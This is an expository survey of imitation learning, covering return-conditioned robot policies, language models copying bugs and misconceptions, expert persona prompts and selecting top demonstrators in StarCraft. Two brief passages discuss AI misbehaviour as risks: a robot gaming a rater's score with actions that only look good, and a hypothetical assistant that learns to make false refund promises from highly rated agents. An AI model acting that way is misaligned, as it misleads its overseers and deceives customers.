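Suppose a robot has to grasp an object and then place it, and the data contain two attempts. The first earned 5 points for a quick grasp and 1 for a clumsy placement. The second earned 1 for a slow grasp and 5 for a precise placement. Both attempts have a return of 6, but a quick grasp followed by a precise placement would earn 10. Combining parts of different attempts in this way is called stitching.

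A policy asked for a return of 6 may copy either grasp. If it grasps quickly, it earns 5, which leaves 1 of the request. The placement that earned 1 in the demonstrations was the clumsy one, so the policy places the object clumsily. If it grasps slowly, it earns 1, which leaves 5, and it places the object precisely. It earns 6 either way. Subtracting rewards from the request helps the policy reach the requested return but also keeps it from doing better.

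The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching, or combining parts of different attempts, "the central limitation" of Decision Transformers. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested stitching in a small maze. Some recorded attempts began at the robot's starting point and missed the goal, while others began elsewhere, passed through the same area and reached it. RvS succeeded almost as often as methods based on dynamic programming, but only because the most common action at the start happened to lead to the shared area. It failed once the researchers added attempts that set off in another direction.

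The Decision Transformer failed in both versions because it takes in the whole path so far, and no recorded attempt from that starting point had reached the goal. Memory therefore hurt performance here, although it helped robot policies trained on demonstrations from several operators.

### Requests higher than any recorded return

If a user asks the robot for 10 points, which no attempt earned, P(R | s, a) and P(R | s) are both zero and the Bayes formula is undefined. The policy's behavior then depends on how the network extends the patterns it learned.

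Asking a model for a high score sometimes works. Chen and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer could score higher in the game Seaquest than any recorded attempt when asked to. Emmons and colleagues trained a policy on data from a mediocre and an expert walking program. It got a return of about 70 when asked for 100, and 105 when asked for 110. The policy could imitate either program but nothing in between, and the higher request evidently switched it to the expert.

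In other cases, a higher request makes the policy worse. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked RvS for returns 70%, 90% and 110% of the way from a random program's return to an expert's. On data from a mediocre running program, the score fell from 43.1 to 36.8 and then 25.5. A plain clone of similar data scores about 43, so the policy with the highest request scored about 40% lower than the clone. On data that included an expert walker, the same three requests raised the score from 65 to 69 and then 106.

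The right request therefore depends on the data, and finding it usually takes trial runs. Filtered cloning has the same difficulty, since someone has to choose what fraction of the data to keep. Srivastava and colleagues capped requests at an estimate of the highest achievable return, which avoided some impossible ones. Without a cap, an early penalty would raise the remaining request, because subtracting a negative reward adds to it.

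In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) studied policies that accept both a requested score and a limit on the total penalty for unsafe behavior. Some of these policies exceeded the limit, and others were far more cautious than necessary. Wachi and colleagues proved that, in nearly deterministic tasks, the gap between requested and actual results consists mainly of a small bias and an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded attempts. Because this error changes smoothly with the request, trials of one request help predict the results of similar ones. Their method starts with cautious requests and tries others only when it predicts they will be safe.

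### Asking for the best return from each situation

Liu and colleagues instead update the requested return at every step of an attempt. Their method, R²CSL, sets it to the highest return that any recorded attempt earned from the current situation onward. In the grasping task, the requested return is 5 once the object is in the robot's hand, however the robot grasped it. The policy then always chooses the precise placement.

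This improves the result but doesn't make it optimal. At the start, both grasps led to the same return of 6, so the policy still picks each half the time and earns 10 or 6, for an average of 8. Liu and colleagues proved that, with perfect knowledge of these best returns, their policy is never worse than one that only subtracts rewards from its first request. They also proved that a version that looks several steps ahead can find the best policy the data allows.

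Real situations rarely repeat exactly, so a network has to estimate the best return. Liu and colleagues trained one to predict a high percentile of the recorded returns. The right percentile depends on how rare good attempts are. In a maze where 10% of the attempts reached the goal, stitching worked with the 95th percentile but not the 85th, and when only 1% reached it, the method needed the 99th. In a game of chance, a high percentile may reflect luck, so this method doesn't replace ESPER.

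On nine datasets from simulated walking robots, a simple RvS network averaged 58.2 with the best of the three fixed requests and 66.9 with R²CSL. Adding R²CSL to a Decision Transformer raised the average only from 74.7 to about 76.5. QT, a method that also learns the value of each action, averaged 89.8. On two medium-sized mazes that require stitching, the RvS version of R²CSL scored at most 0.5 out of 100. The proof guarantees that the method does no harm under ideal conditions, but not that it will do a useful amount of stitching in practice.

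Liu and colleagues describe two methods that other researchers have used to address the same problem. One replaces the recorded returns with estimates from dynamic programming. The other, the Elastic Decision Transformer, shortens the policy's memory when its recent history hurts its performance.

### Judging one action at a time

A robot policy can also condition on whether a single action was better than usual. The measure is the action's advantage:

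A(s, a) = expected return after taking a in s − expected return from s

A network called a value function estimates expected returns. Engineers label each recorded action "good" if its advantage is above some threshold, train the policy with this label as an input, and then always set the label to "good" when they run the policy.

If the estimates are right, this removes the problem of luck. In the version of the gambling game where 70% of demonstrators gamble, the average return is 0.7 × (−2.5) + 0.3 × 1 = −1.45. The gamble's advantage is therefore −1.05, and the safe action's is 2.45. With a threshold of zero, only the safe action counts as good, no matter how many gamblers won.

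Conditioning on advantages can also stitch together the good parts of different attempts. In the grasping task, the expected return once the object is in the hand is 3, the average of 1 and 5. A quick grasp is therefore worth 5 + 3 = 8 and a slow one 1 + 3 = 4, compared with an average of 6 at the start. The quick grasp and the precise placement each have an advantage of 2, so a policy asked for good actions chooses both and earns 10. This works because the value function uses both attempts to estimate the return after the grasp. If it used only the return of the attempt that each action came from, every advantage would be zero.

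Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used this method in π∗0.6, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The company says that training on human demonstrations easily gets a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time or work as fast as a person is very hard. It therefore also trained the model on corrections from people who step in when the robot goes wrong, and on the robot's own attempts. In *π∗0.6* (2025), a value function trained alongside the model gives each action a yes-or-no advantage label.

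In the conference version of the work, Amin and colleagues (2026) report that the robots folded varied laundry in real homes, assembled boxes in a factory and made espresso on a professional machine, and could run for hours. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains don't measure the effect of conditioning alone, because the corrections and the robot's own practice contributed to them. Corrections and practice can also supply actions that no demonstrator took, which conditioning on a fixed record cannot do.

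Asking more strongly for good behavior has risks here too. Some earlier work amplified the effect of the "good" label when running the policy, but *π∗0.6* warns that too much amplification pushes a policy toward the most extreme actions in its range and makes a robot's movements aggressive.

The company's later models appear to add labels beyond good and bad. According to *pi models*, an unofficial timeline, a newer generation also trains on failed attempts and on descriptions of how the robot or person did the task. Such labels could separate speed, method and skill, which a single return combines into one number.

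## Do language models write at the level of their average author?

A language model trained only to predict text tends to match the quality of the text it is continuing, so it has no single level of quality. The leading models of 2026 do better than most people in many fields and often better than experts. Much of this advantage comes from later training that rewards good answers instead of teaching the model to copy human ones. Recent models still reproduce some common human errors, and telling them to answer as an expert rarely makes them more accurate.

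### Three stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in text by millions of people. This is behavior cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Because the model learns from tokens rather than authors, an author's weight depends on how much they wrote and how many copies of it the training data contains.

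Developers also change the weighting by leaving text out. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes a leading method in which a classifier scores web documents that have already passed simpler filters, and developers keep only the top 10%. The average author in such a collection probably writes better than the average author on the web.

In the next stage, fine-tuning on demonstrations, annotators (people who write or judge examples for the developer) answer sample requests, and the model learns to predict their answers. This is still behavior cloning, but training scores only the model's predictions of the answer's tokens and uses the request as context (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The model now imitates a small group of people who are trying to give good answers.

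Reinforcement learning replaces imitation with a reward. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. This objective does not tie the model to the level of any author.

Imitation can leave a language model with much room to improve. An early example from programming is Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public Python code and introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). One version solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems in a single attempt. When it made 100 attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. The model could already write correct programs for most of the problems, but most of its attempts failed.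 A reward for passing the tests can make correct programs more common.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its model of that name, credited reinforcement learning with a similar effect on prose, arguing that this training is the main reason language models surpass human annotators on some tasks.

### Bugs in the prompt

Codex trained on 159 GB of code from the code-sharing website GitHub. Chen and colleagues expected a model trained to continue such code to match its quality, including its faults. They tested this on 158 short problems. For 30 of them, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step too early. They then prompted the model with a new problem, preceded by three correctly solved examples, three examples with subtle bugs, or no examples.

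Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples, even though these were separate functions that the new program didn't use. Adding a comment telling it to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. By default, with no examples, it also wrote significantly worse code than it was capable of, although correct examples may also have helped in other ways, such as by showing the expected format.

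Larger models wrote more correct code overall, but the gap between their performance on correct and buggy prompts grew. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes this to imitation. In the training data, buggy code is likely to come before more buggy code, and larger models learn this pattern better. This fits the idea that a model infers the demonstrator's skill from the context. The gap may instead have grown because the buggy prompts were unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common bugs.

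A bug does far more damage when it is inside the program the model has to finish. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), such bugs lowered the success rates of several models from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. The models succeeded more often, 3.9–9.3% of the time, when they had to write the whole program themselves. In 90% of cases, their most common completions were the same as without the bug. This looks more like a failure to detect the bug than imitation of a careless programmer.

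Later studies looked at programmers' real mistakes. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on completing bug-prone code. GPT-4 was right 12.27% of the time, compared with 29.85% for ordinary code. The drop could mean that bug-prone code is harder to complete. But 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to bugs in the projects' history, which is stronger evidence of copying.

A model might reproduce a bug because it memorized that line or because the mistake is a natural one. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, tried to separate these causes. They took 16,899 one-line bugs from Java projects, together with the corrected lines, and searched a large collection of training data for both versions. They found neither version for 67% of the pairs, only the correction for 14% and only the bug for 7%. They then had small open models complete each line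 five times, based on the code before it.

The models reproduced the buggy line far more often than the correction, even when the training data contained only the correction. Training on the bug made them more likely to write it, but memorizing that line can't fully explain the result. These bugs probably resemble what programmers usually write at such a point, as Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, since a person found every bug in the collection natural enough to write, and many got past testing. The corrections also tended to be longer, which makes an exact match less likely.

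The same models had learned something that favors the corrections, since in 68% to 79% of pairs the correction's least probable token was more probable than the bug's. But when a model samples its output, it writes a line in proportion to the probability of the whole line, so this advantage doesn't stop it from writing the bug.

Untidy code seems to matter much less than wrong code. Trivedi (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, made pairs of software projects that behaved identically but differed in how clean their code was. In 660 trials, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code completed its tasks equally often in both. In the cleaner projects it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already opened 34% less often. The study doesn't rule out imitation of style, because completion rates don't measure whether the agent's own additions were untidy too.

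None of these newer studies repeats the Codex experiment on a leading model of 2026. The closest is the test with wrong draft solutions, in which GPT-5 lost much less accuracy than a weaker model.

### Popular falsehoods

When many people share a misconception, a model's most probable answer may be false. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

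The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models usually do better on other language tasks. Lin and colleagues said this would be expected if the models had learned the false answers from their training text. They suggested that training with a goal other than imitating web text would improve truthfulness more than making the models bigger.

Meta's results support that suggestion. The pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave answers that were both truthful and informative 50.18% of the time, a stricter measure than the one behind the 58%. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the figure was 64.14%, but the comparison doesn't show how much each stage contributed. Human feedback can correct a misconception only if the people giving the feedback don't share it.

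*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found that models believed myths, such as that handwriting reveals personality, less than people did. The web contains both the myths and their refutations, so this may be a case of skill selection, in which models do better because experts wrote much of the text about the myths.

High scores on TruthfulQA have become harder to interpret. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that the benchmark's truthful answers are longer and more cautious than its false ones. A classifier that used this difference in style could rank a truthful answer above a false one about 73% of the time. A model that chooses between prepared answers could therefore score fairly well by selecting for cautious wording alone.

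### Labeling training text by quality

Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy for Codex's imitation of buggy code. Developers could label the training code by quality and then ask the model for the high-quality kind, much as a chess model can take a rating as an input. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues developed such a method for text and called it conditional training:

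1. A reward function R gives a score to each segment of the training text, usually a sentence or a line.
2. A special marker before the segment labels it "good" if its score is at least some threshold t, and "bad" otherwise.
3. The model trains on all the text, including the markers.
4. When someone uses the model, the prompt starts with the "good" marker.

This keeps the bad text as a source of knowledge about language, whereas filtering discards it. The undesirable content included toxic language and personal information, so "good" text meant acceptable text, not necessarily text by a skilled author.

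Models trained with the labels became somewhat worse at matching ordinary text, probably because ordinary text has no labels. Korbak and colleagues thought that leaving some of the training text unlabeled would reduce this problem. Adding the labels only after pretraining caused a notable drop in content quality and general ability during the first 100 million tokens, while the model learned what the labels meant.

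Later work used labels that were already available with the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), each document began with the web address it came from, which gives some indication of who wrote it. Near the end of training, the researchers removed the addresses so that the model could work without them. The method sped up pretraining by as much as 33%. Putting a suitable address in the prompt improved results further and reduced harmful output. The researchers ran each experiment only once and didn't know why the method worked.

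Labels can also make a model worse at judging unlabeled text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this on text from artificial grammars, whose hidden properties the researchers knew. With short prompts, a model trained with labels inferred these properties less accurately than one trained without them. With longer prompts, it caught up and did better on downstream tasks. A model that receives the label in training has less need to learn to infer it from a few words.

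### Telling a model that it is an expert

A user can try to get better answers without specially training the model by starting the prompt with "You are a world-class physicist". If a model imitates whichever author the context suggests, this should raise the level of its answers. Developers of leading models have recommended such prompts, but the prompts mostly haven't improved accuracy in controlled tests.

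*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from OpenAI and Google on 198 doctoral-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, at a temperature of 1. On the science questions, telling a model it was an expert did not reliably improve its answers, even when the expertise matched the subject. On the other set, five of the six models showed no significant improvement from any expert description. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash. For example, describing it as an engineering expert raised its score by 8.9 percentage points. A newer Gemini model showed no such gain.

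The baseline may explain part of the null result, at least on the science questions. The standard instructions for those questions already told the model that it was "a very intelligent assistant," so the test measured what an expert description adds to that.

Asking for less skill had a clearer effect. Descriptions of a layperson, a young child and a toddler all lowered o4-mini's accuracy on the science questions. A chess model given a low rating likewise stops using some of the information it has. In one exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.8 points when it played a young child, but with dozens of comparisons, that could be chance. The same model refused to answer in about 10 or 11 of every 25 attempts when its assigned expertise didn't match the question.

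Telling a model that it is an expert can even reduce its accuracy. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) studied six models, including small open ones such as Mistral-7B. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without an expert description to 68.0% with a short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but miscounted the outcomes when told that it was an expert in mathematics.

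Their descriptions did change other behavior. On open-ended tasks scored out of 10 by another language model, expert descriptions raised scores by 0.65 points for extracting information from text and lowered them by 0.65 for programming. A description of a safety monitor raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused in one test from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues concluded that such prompts strengthen tone, format and caution, which models learn in the later stages of training, but interfere with recalling facts from pretraining.

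Asking a model to answer as an expert may also make its answers sound more expert without making them more accurate. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without an expert role. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which ones used the role.

| Measure | No role | General expert role |
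|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.823 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 |
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 |
| Average of all six measures | 4.390 | 4.373 |

The role helped slightly when people asked for advice and hurt when they asked for an explanation. A language model used as a judge may also rate an answer as deep just because it uses technical vocabulary.

Other studies are more favorable. *mimeo* (2026) cites a study of nine models and 27 tasks in which expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference. It also cites a study of 162 roles in which adding a role didn't reliably improve accuracy.

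The effect may have been larger in the past. Lennart Meincke, who worked on *Playing Pretend*, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that such roles matter less today than people assumed when language models first came out. This is likely because training after pretraining already teaches models to give the best answer they can, so the request adds little. The three controlled tests all used models with this later training, so they provide little evidence of how a purely pretrained model would respond.

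Good examples in the prompt may work better than a description of the author. In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), a model fine-tuned on planning problems received examples of either optimal or random play before it acted. On five-step problems, it fell 3% to 5% short of the best possible result after optimal examples and about 20% short after random ones. On problems with 10 or 15 steps, it fell about 15% short after optimal examples and 20% short after random ones. Good examples also contain useful moves, so the difference doesn't show that the model inferred a higher level of skill.

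### Annotators of uneven skill

Fine-tuning on written answers brings back the problem of mixed demonstrators on a smaller scale. Meta's developers found that their annotators' writing varied considerably, even among proficient ones, and that Llama 2 learned this variation, including the poorly written answers. Data from different suppliers also led to markedly different models. The developers believed that the most skilled annotators set the upper limit for a model trained this way. The averaging result implies that a model that samples its answers should usually fall below that limit, near the annotators' average.

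The developers compared 180 human answers with the fine-tuned model's and found that the model's were often just as good. They therefore moved more of the annotators' effort from writing answers to choosing the better of two answers from the model. They thought that annotators differ less when they compare answers than when they write them. They trained reward models on more than 1.4 million such choices to predict which answer people would prefer, and then used these models in reinforcement learning.

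The accuracy of the reward models helps explain why the worst answers gradually disappeared. When people had found one answer significantly better, the safety reward model scored that answer higher 94.3% of the time, but when they had found almost no difference, its ranking matched theirs only 55.3% of the time, little better than chance. Such a reward is good at identifying clearly bad answers but gives little guidance on how to improve a good one.

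Another approach keeps the annotators' answers but estimates how much to trust each annotator. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) adapts ILEED to language models that choose among fixed labels. ILEED estimates expertise from the demonstrators' identities alone. In *REALM*, the language model takes the place of the ideal policy, and each annotator has a single expertise value.

The table shows the accuracy of a model with 250 million parameters when several annotators had labeled the same texts. "Error rates first" is an older method that estimates each annotator's errors and chooses one label per text before training.

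| Task | All labels | Majority vote | Error rates first | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxic comments | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Film reviews | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

The annotators for the emotions task were trained raters of similar quality, and no method helped much. For the other tasks, Ghiasvand and colleagues deliberately combined the most and least accurate annotators, so the gains would probably be smaller with an ordinary group. On toxic comments, taking the majority vote worked worse than using every label.

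One simulation tested REALM in a case where it should have failed. Three annotators answered two-option questions, and one was right 90% of the time while the other two were wrong 90% of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning, the largest model, with 780 million parameters, was only 26% accurate, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because it learned the majority's wrong answers. REALM reached 76%.

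ILEED's formula alone doesn't explain this success, because it fits the labels better if the two bad annotators are the experts and the good one is guessing. The average log-probability of a label is then −0.45, compared with −0.57 if the good annotator is the expert. The language model probably knew many of the answers from pretraining, which moved the estimates toward the annotator who agreed with it. This wouldn't help with a misconception the model had also learned in pretraining. The experiments also used small models and fixed labels, so they don't show how well the method would work on written answers.

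### A few excellent demonstrations

A small number of carefully chosen answers can be enough for fine-tuning. The best-known example is LIMA, a 2023 experiment by Zhou and colleagues. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, its 1,000 carefully chosen examples matched the results of more than 50,000 noisy ones. Meta's developers also saw a notable improvement in Llama 2 when they set aside millions of examples from outside sources in favor of fewer, better ones, stopping at 27,540. The outside examples also lacked variety, so the writers' skill may not account for all of the improvement.

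*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) connects such results with the hypothesis that a pretrained model already has most of the abilities it needs, and that fine-tuning mainly selects a style. Fine-tuning would then shift the mixture policy's weight toward authors who write like the annotators, which should take far less data than learning to write. A robot policy trained from scratch starts without such abilities, which may be why removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on the nut-fitting task.

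Pretraining has to supply those abilities, so it needs far more text, but quality can partly replace quantity there too. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained on four passes through 570 billion tokens of high-quality text. The developers had previously found that repeating good text can work better than training once on a larger, lower-quality collection, so they chose to repeat it here.

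Training on cleaner text can help a model predict worse text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) scrambled the words in a varying share of the training documents. Models trained on collections with a smaller share of scrambled documents generally did better even on collections with a larger share, although this didn't hold for models trained on entirely unscrambled text. With unlimited data, a model would predict a partly scrambled collection best by training on the same mixture, but when data is limited, it learns more about the language from each clean document than from a scrambled one.

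## Does copying only the best demonstrators solve the problem?

Copying only the best demonstrators helps if enough data remains and whoever chooses them can recognize skill. Training on everyone's data first and then on only the best demonstrators' data usually works better, probably because a model still learns a lot from weaker demonstrators. Neither method removes errors that the best demonstrators share or that whoever chooses them mistakes for skill.

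Copying only the best demonstrators, or filtered cloning, raises the average that the model reproduces. It also requires no trial and error by the model, and every action in the training data comes from a skilled person. But it leaves less data to learn from.

### Copying the best StarCraft players

StarCraft II is a computer game in which two players build bases and armies and fight in real time. Its publisher gives players a matchmaking rating (MMR), similar to Elo, that runs from 0 to about 7,000. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar became the first program to reach the game's top league. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that AlphaStar first learned by imitating human players. It trained on 971,000 games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%, and then on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200.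 In the one matchup tested, this second stage raised its win rate against a built-in computer opponent from 87% to 96%.

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens without the first stage. The table shows win rates against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. Each game supplies two recordings, one from each player's side.

| Players copied | Recordings | Win rate |
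|---|---|---|
| Everyone rated above 3,500 | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Only those above 6,000 | 64,894 | 65% |
| Only those above 6,000, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
| Everyone above 3,500, then wins by those above 6,200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

Copying only the top players lowered the win rate by 19 percentage points, while copying them in a second stage of training raised it by 5. The model also received each player's rating as an input, and the researchers set this to the highest value when it played. The second stage therefore improved a model that was already set to the highest rating.

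Mathieu and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller number of recordings. A random tenth of the data worked almost as well as all of it, but much smaller sets did significantly worse, and players above 6,000 supplied only 2.3% of the data. They trained only one model per row of the table, so small differences may be due to chance.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *SCC*, tested the effect of quality more fairly by comparing two sets of games of similar size. At its best point in training, a model that copied 17,173 games by players rated above 5,300 won about 85% of the time against a built-in opponent. A model that copied 15,579 games by players rated above 4,300 won about 10 percentage points less often. The model trained on the 17,173 games also did better than one trained on the full collection of 105,034.

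The two projects' results on selection seem to conflict because Wang and colleagues' model was getting almost nothing from the extra games. With the same training settings, 4,638 games had worked about as well as 105,034, so discarding most of them did little harm. The full collection became more useful when they increased the batch size, the number of examples used for each update to the network. Their best model first copied all the players in large batches, then copied 3,458 wins by players above 5,500. It won more than 97% of its games.

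Win rates this close to 100% leave little room to measure improvement. In Mathieu and colleagues' tournament, the second stage raised their model's Elo rating from 1380 to 1485, an expected score of about 0.65 against the version without it. For a version of AlphaStar with a separate network for each of the game's three factions, the rating rose from 1280 to 1545, an expected score of 0.82.

Lowering the temperature helped almost as much and didn't require anyone to judge the demonstrators. At a temperature of 0.8, Mathieu and colleagues' model trained on all demonstrators won 88% of its games against the built-in opponent, up from 84%. The same change raised the win rate of the model trained in both stages from 90% to 95%, so the two remedies evidently don't just remove the same errors.

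### What weak demonstrations teach a robot

Robot developers also train models on a broad set of demonstrations first and a selected set afterwards. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot model from Physical Intelligence that first learned from about 10,000 hours of demonstrations, covering 68 tasks and seven kinds of robot. The developers then tuned it for particular tasks on curated demonstrations that used a consistent and fluent strategy. The simplest tasks needed 5 hours of such demonstrations, and the hardest needed 100 or more.

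One argument for keeping the weaker data is that good demonstrations rarely contain mistakes, so a model trained only on them doesn't learn to recover from mistakes. Suppose a skilled operator drops a shirt once in 50 attempts and a clumsy one once in 5. A hundred demonstrations from the skilled operator contain about two drops, and a hundred from the clumsy one contain about 20. The robot needs examples of recovery because it will probably drop shirts more often than the skilled operator does, but the clumsy operator's drops help only if that operator knows what to do after dropping a shirt.

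On difficult tasks such as folding laundry and packing eggs, models trained in both stages generally did better than models trained in only one. This fits the argument that broad data teaches recovery, but the broad data also taught the model about many objects and movements, which could explain the improvement. In a separate test on simpler tasks, broad training helped more when the new task resembled those in the broad data, which suggests that it taught more than recovery. Black and colleagues averaged results over only 10 attempts per task and did not count recoveries.

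Physical Intelligence later tested selection more directly. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) ranked human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and fold quality. They trained models on the top 30%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations and on all of them, with and without quality labels. Adding weaker demonstrations could make the model worse without labels, but with labels the model kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality fell.

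The labels recorded how long each attempt took, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and when the robot made mistakes. When running the robot, the developers requested a quality of 5, no mistakes and a time near the fast end of the recorded range. The model therefore learned how to act partly from weak demonstrations, but it was not asked to match their quality. On several difficult tasks, π0.7 matched models that the company had tuned separately for each task, even though it had no second stage of training on curated data.

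π0.7's training data also included both successful and failed attempts by earlier models. Leaving out all of these attempts made π0.7 worse on every task in one comparison, mainly in successes per hour. But some of the attempts came from models that had improved through reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show how much the failures contributed.

### Copying someone more able

Copies of very strong players can fall far short of them. After its second stage, which used only players rated above 6,200, AlphaStar played people online and earned ratings of 3,947, 3,607 and 3,544 with the three factions. This put it above 84% of players. But its first stage had copied the top 22%, and roughly three quarters of that group would rank above it. The final version reached about 6,000 after reinforcement learning, with the same reaction delays and limit on its rate of actions, so those restrictions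 don't explain the gap. Allie similarly fell short of 2500-rated chess players.

An imperfect copy of an expert could do worse than a good copy of someone less skilled. Suppose an expert's attack in a game works only if five moves in a row are exactly right. The expert finds each move 98% of the time, so the attack succeeds about 90% of the time. A copy that finds each move 80% of the time succeeds only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If an average player wins 50% of the time with a simple defensive plan, and a copy of that player wins 48% of the time, the average player is better to copy.

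Christiano's block-stacking robot is an extreme case, because the closest it can come to imitating a person is to fail every time. His essay on Arbital suggests, among other replies, having the person operate the machine by remote control, so that the record contains only actions the machine can take. Robot demonstrations are often recorded this way, but remote control doesn't help a machine reproduce an expert's reasoning.

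Christiano also proposed that the machine copy a person who works with another AI. If that AI handles the basic movements, the person only has to demonstrate how to combine them. He thought the most obvious response was to give up strict imitation and have the robot maximize either the result or a rater's score for how well it does the intended behavior. Stacking the blocks slowly would then count as success. But this brings back the danger that the robot will find actions that only look good to the rater, which Christiano hoped to avoid by improving imitation itself.

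π0.7 shows that a model trained by imitation can sometimes adapt its demonstrators' methods to a different body. Ai and colleagues had it fold shirts with a large two-armed robot for which they had no laundry demonstrations. On a smaller robot, people had often approached the cloth with a tilted gripper. The model used a vertical grasp, which suited the larger arms, and succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators who had never folded shirts with that robot succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model had learned other tasks on the large robot, so it had examples of movements that suited it. Christiano's robot has no examples of slow, successful stacking.

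Evidence from games doesn't support the stronger claim that copying better players produces a worse player. When Wang and colleagues compared groups at similar data sizes, copying the stronger group worked better. Allie also played far better when imitating 2500-rated players than when imitating 1100-rated ones. The objection is more convincing for tasks where an almost-right action does more damage than a cautious one.

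### Luck in the scores

Selecting the top scorers also helps less than you would expect from their scores, because some people score well through luck. Suppose an engineer scores every demonstrator once, and the scores follow a bell curve. If half the variance in scores comes from skill and half from luck, then on average only half of a person's distance from the mean reflects skill.

| Share of demonstrators kept | Average score above the mean | Average true skill above the mean |
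|---|---|---|
| Half | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| A tenth | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| A hundredth | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| A thousandth | 33.7 | 16.8 |

The top tenth score 17.5 points above the mean, but their true skill is only 8.8 points above it. If they repeated the task, their average score would fall to about 8.8 above the mean. An engineer who expected a gain of 17.5 might wrongly blame the copy for the difference.

A judge who could see true skill would do better, but not twice as well. Skill has a variance of 50 in this example, so its standard deviation is 7.1, and the most skilled tenth average 12.4 points above the mean. Scoring everyone four times and averaging the scores would cancel some of the luck, and the selected tenth would then average 11.1 points above the mean in skill.

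Stricter selection has diminishing returns. Going from the top tenth to the top hundredth adds 4.5 points of skill but removes nine tenths of the remaining data.

Choosing people by their long-run results is therefore safer than choosing individual attempts, in which luck matters more. A single win is much weaker evidence of skill than a StarCraft rating, which summarizes many games, because the game usually pairs players with similar ratings. This may partly explain why restricting the data from players rated above 6,000 to their wins lowered the model's win rate further. The restriction halved the data and probably did little to raise the players' average skill.

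### The judge's errors

Selecting the best demonstrators helps less when luck affects their ratings, but it can do harm when the judge consistently misjudges quality. Suppose a company trains an assistant to copy the tenth of its customer service agents with the highest customer ratings. Two percent of all agents get top ratings by promising refunds that the company will not pay. If all of them are in the top tenth, they make up 20% of the agents copied. An assistant that reproduces behaviors as often as they appear in its training data would then make false promises up to ten times as often as one trained on all the agents, even though it was never rewarded for making them.

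Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the customers would keep making the same mistake. An overseer who chooses which people an AI should copy can similarly pass on misjudgments. In the earlier recycling bin experiment, an automatic measure of quality favored sliding demonstrations, the method that later failed.

The best demonstrators can also share errors, even when the judge has identified them correctly. Suppose that advanced training includes one false rule. On a question with two possible answers, the rule leads 70% of the top tenth and 40% of everyone else to the wrong one. In the whole group, 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40%, or 43%, are wrong. A model that always gives its demonstrators' most common answer would therefore be right if it copied everyone, but wrong if it copied only the top tenth.

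### How much selection can amplify a bad behavior

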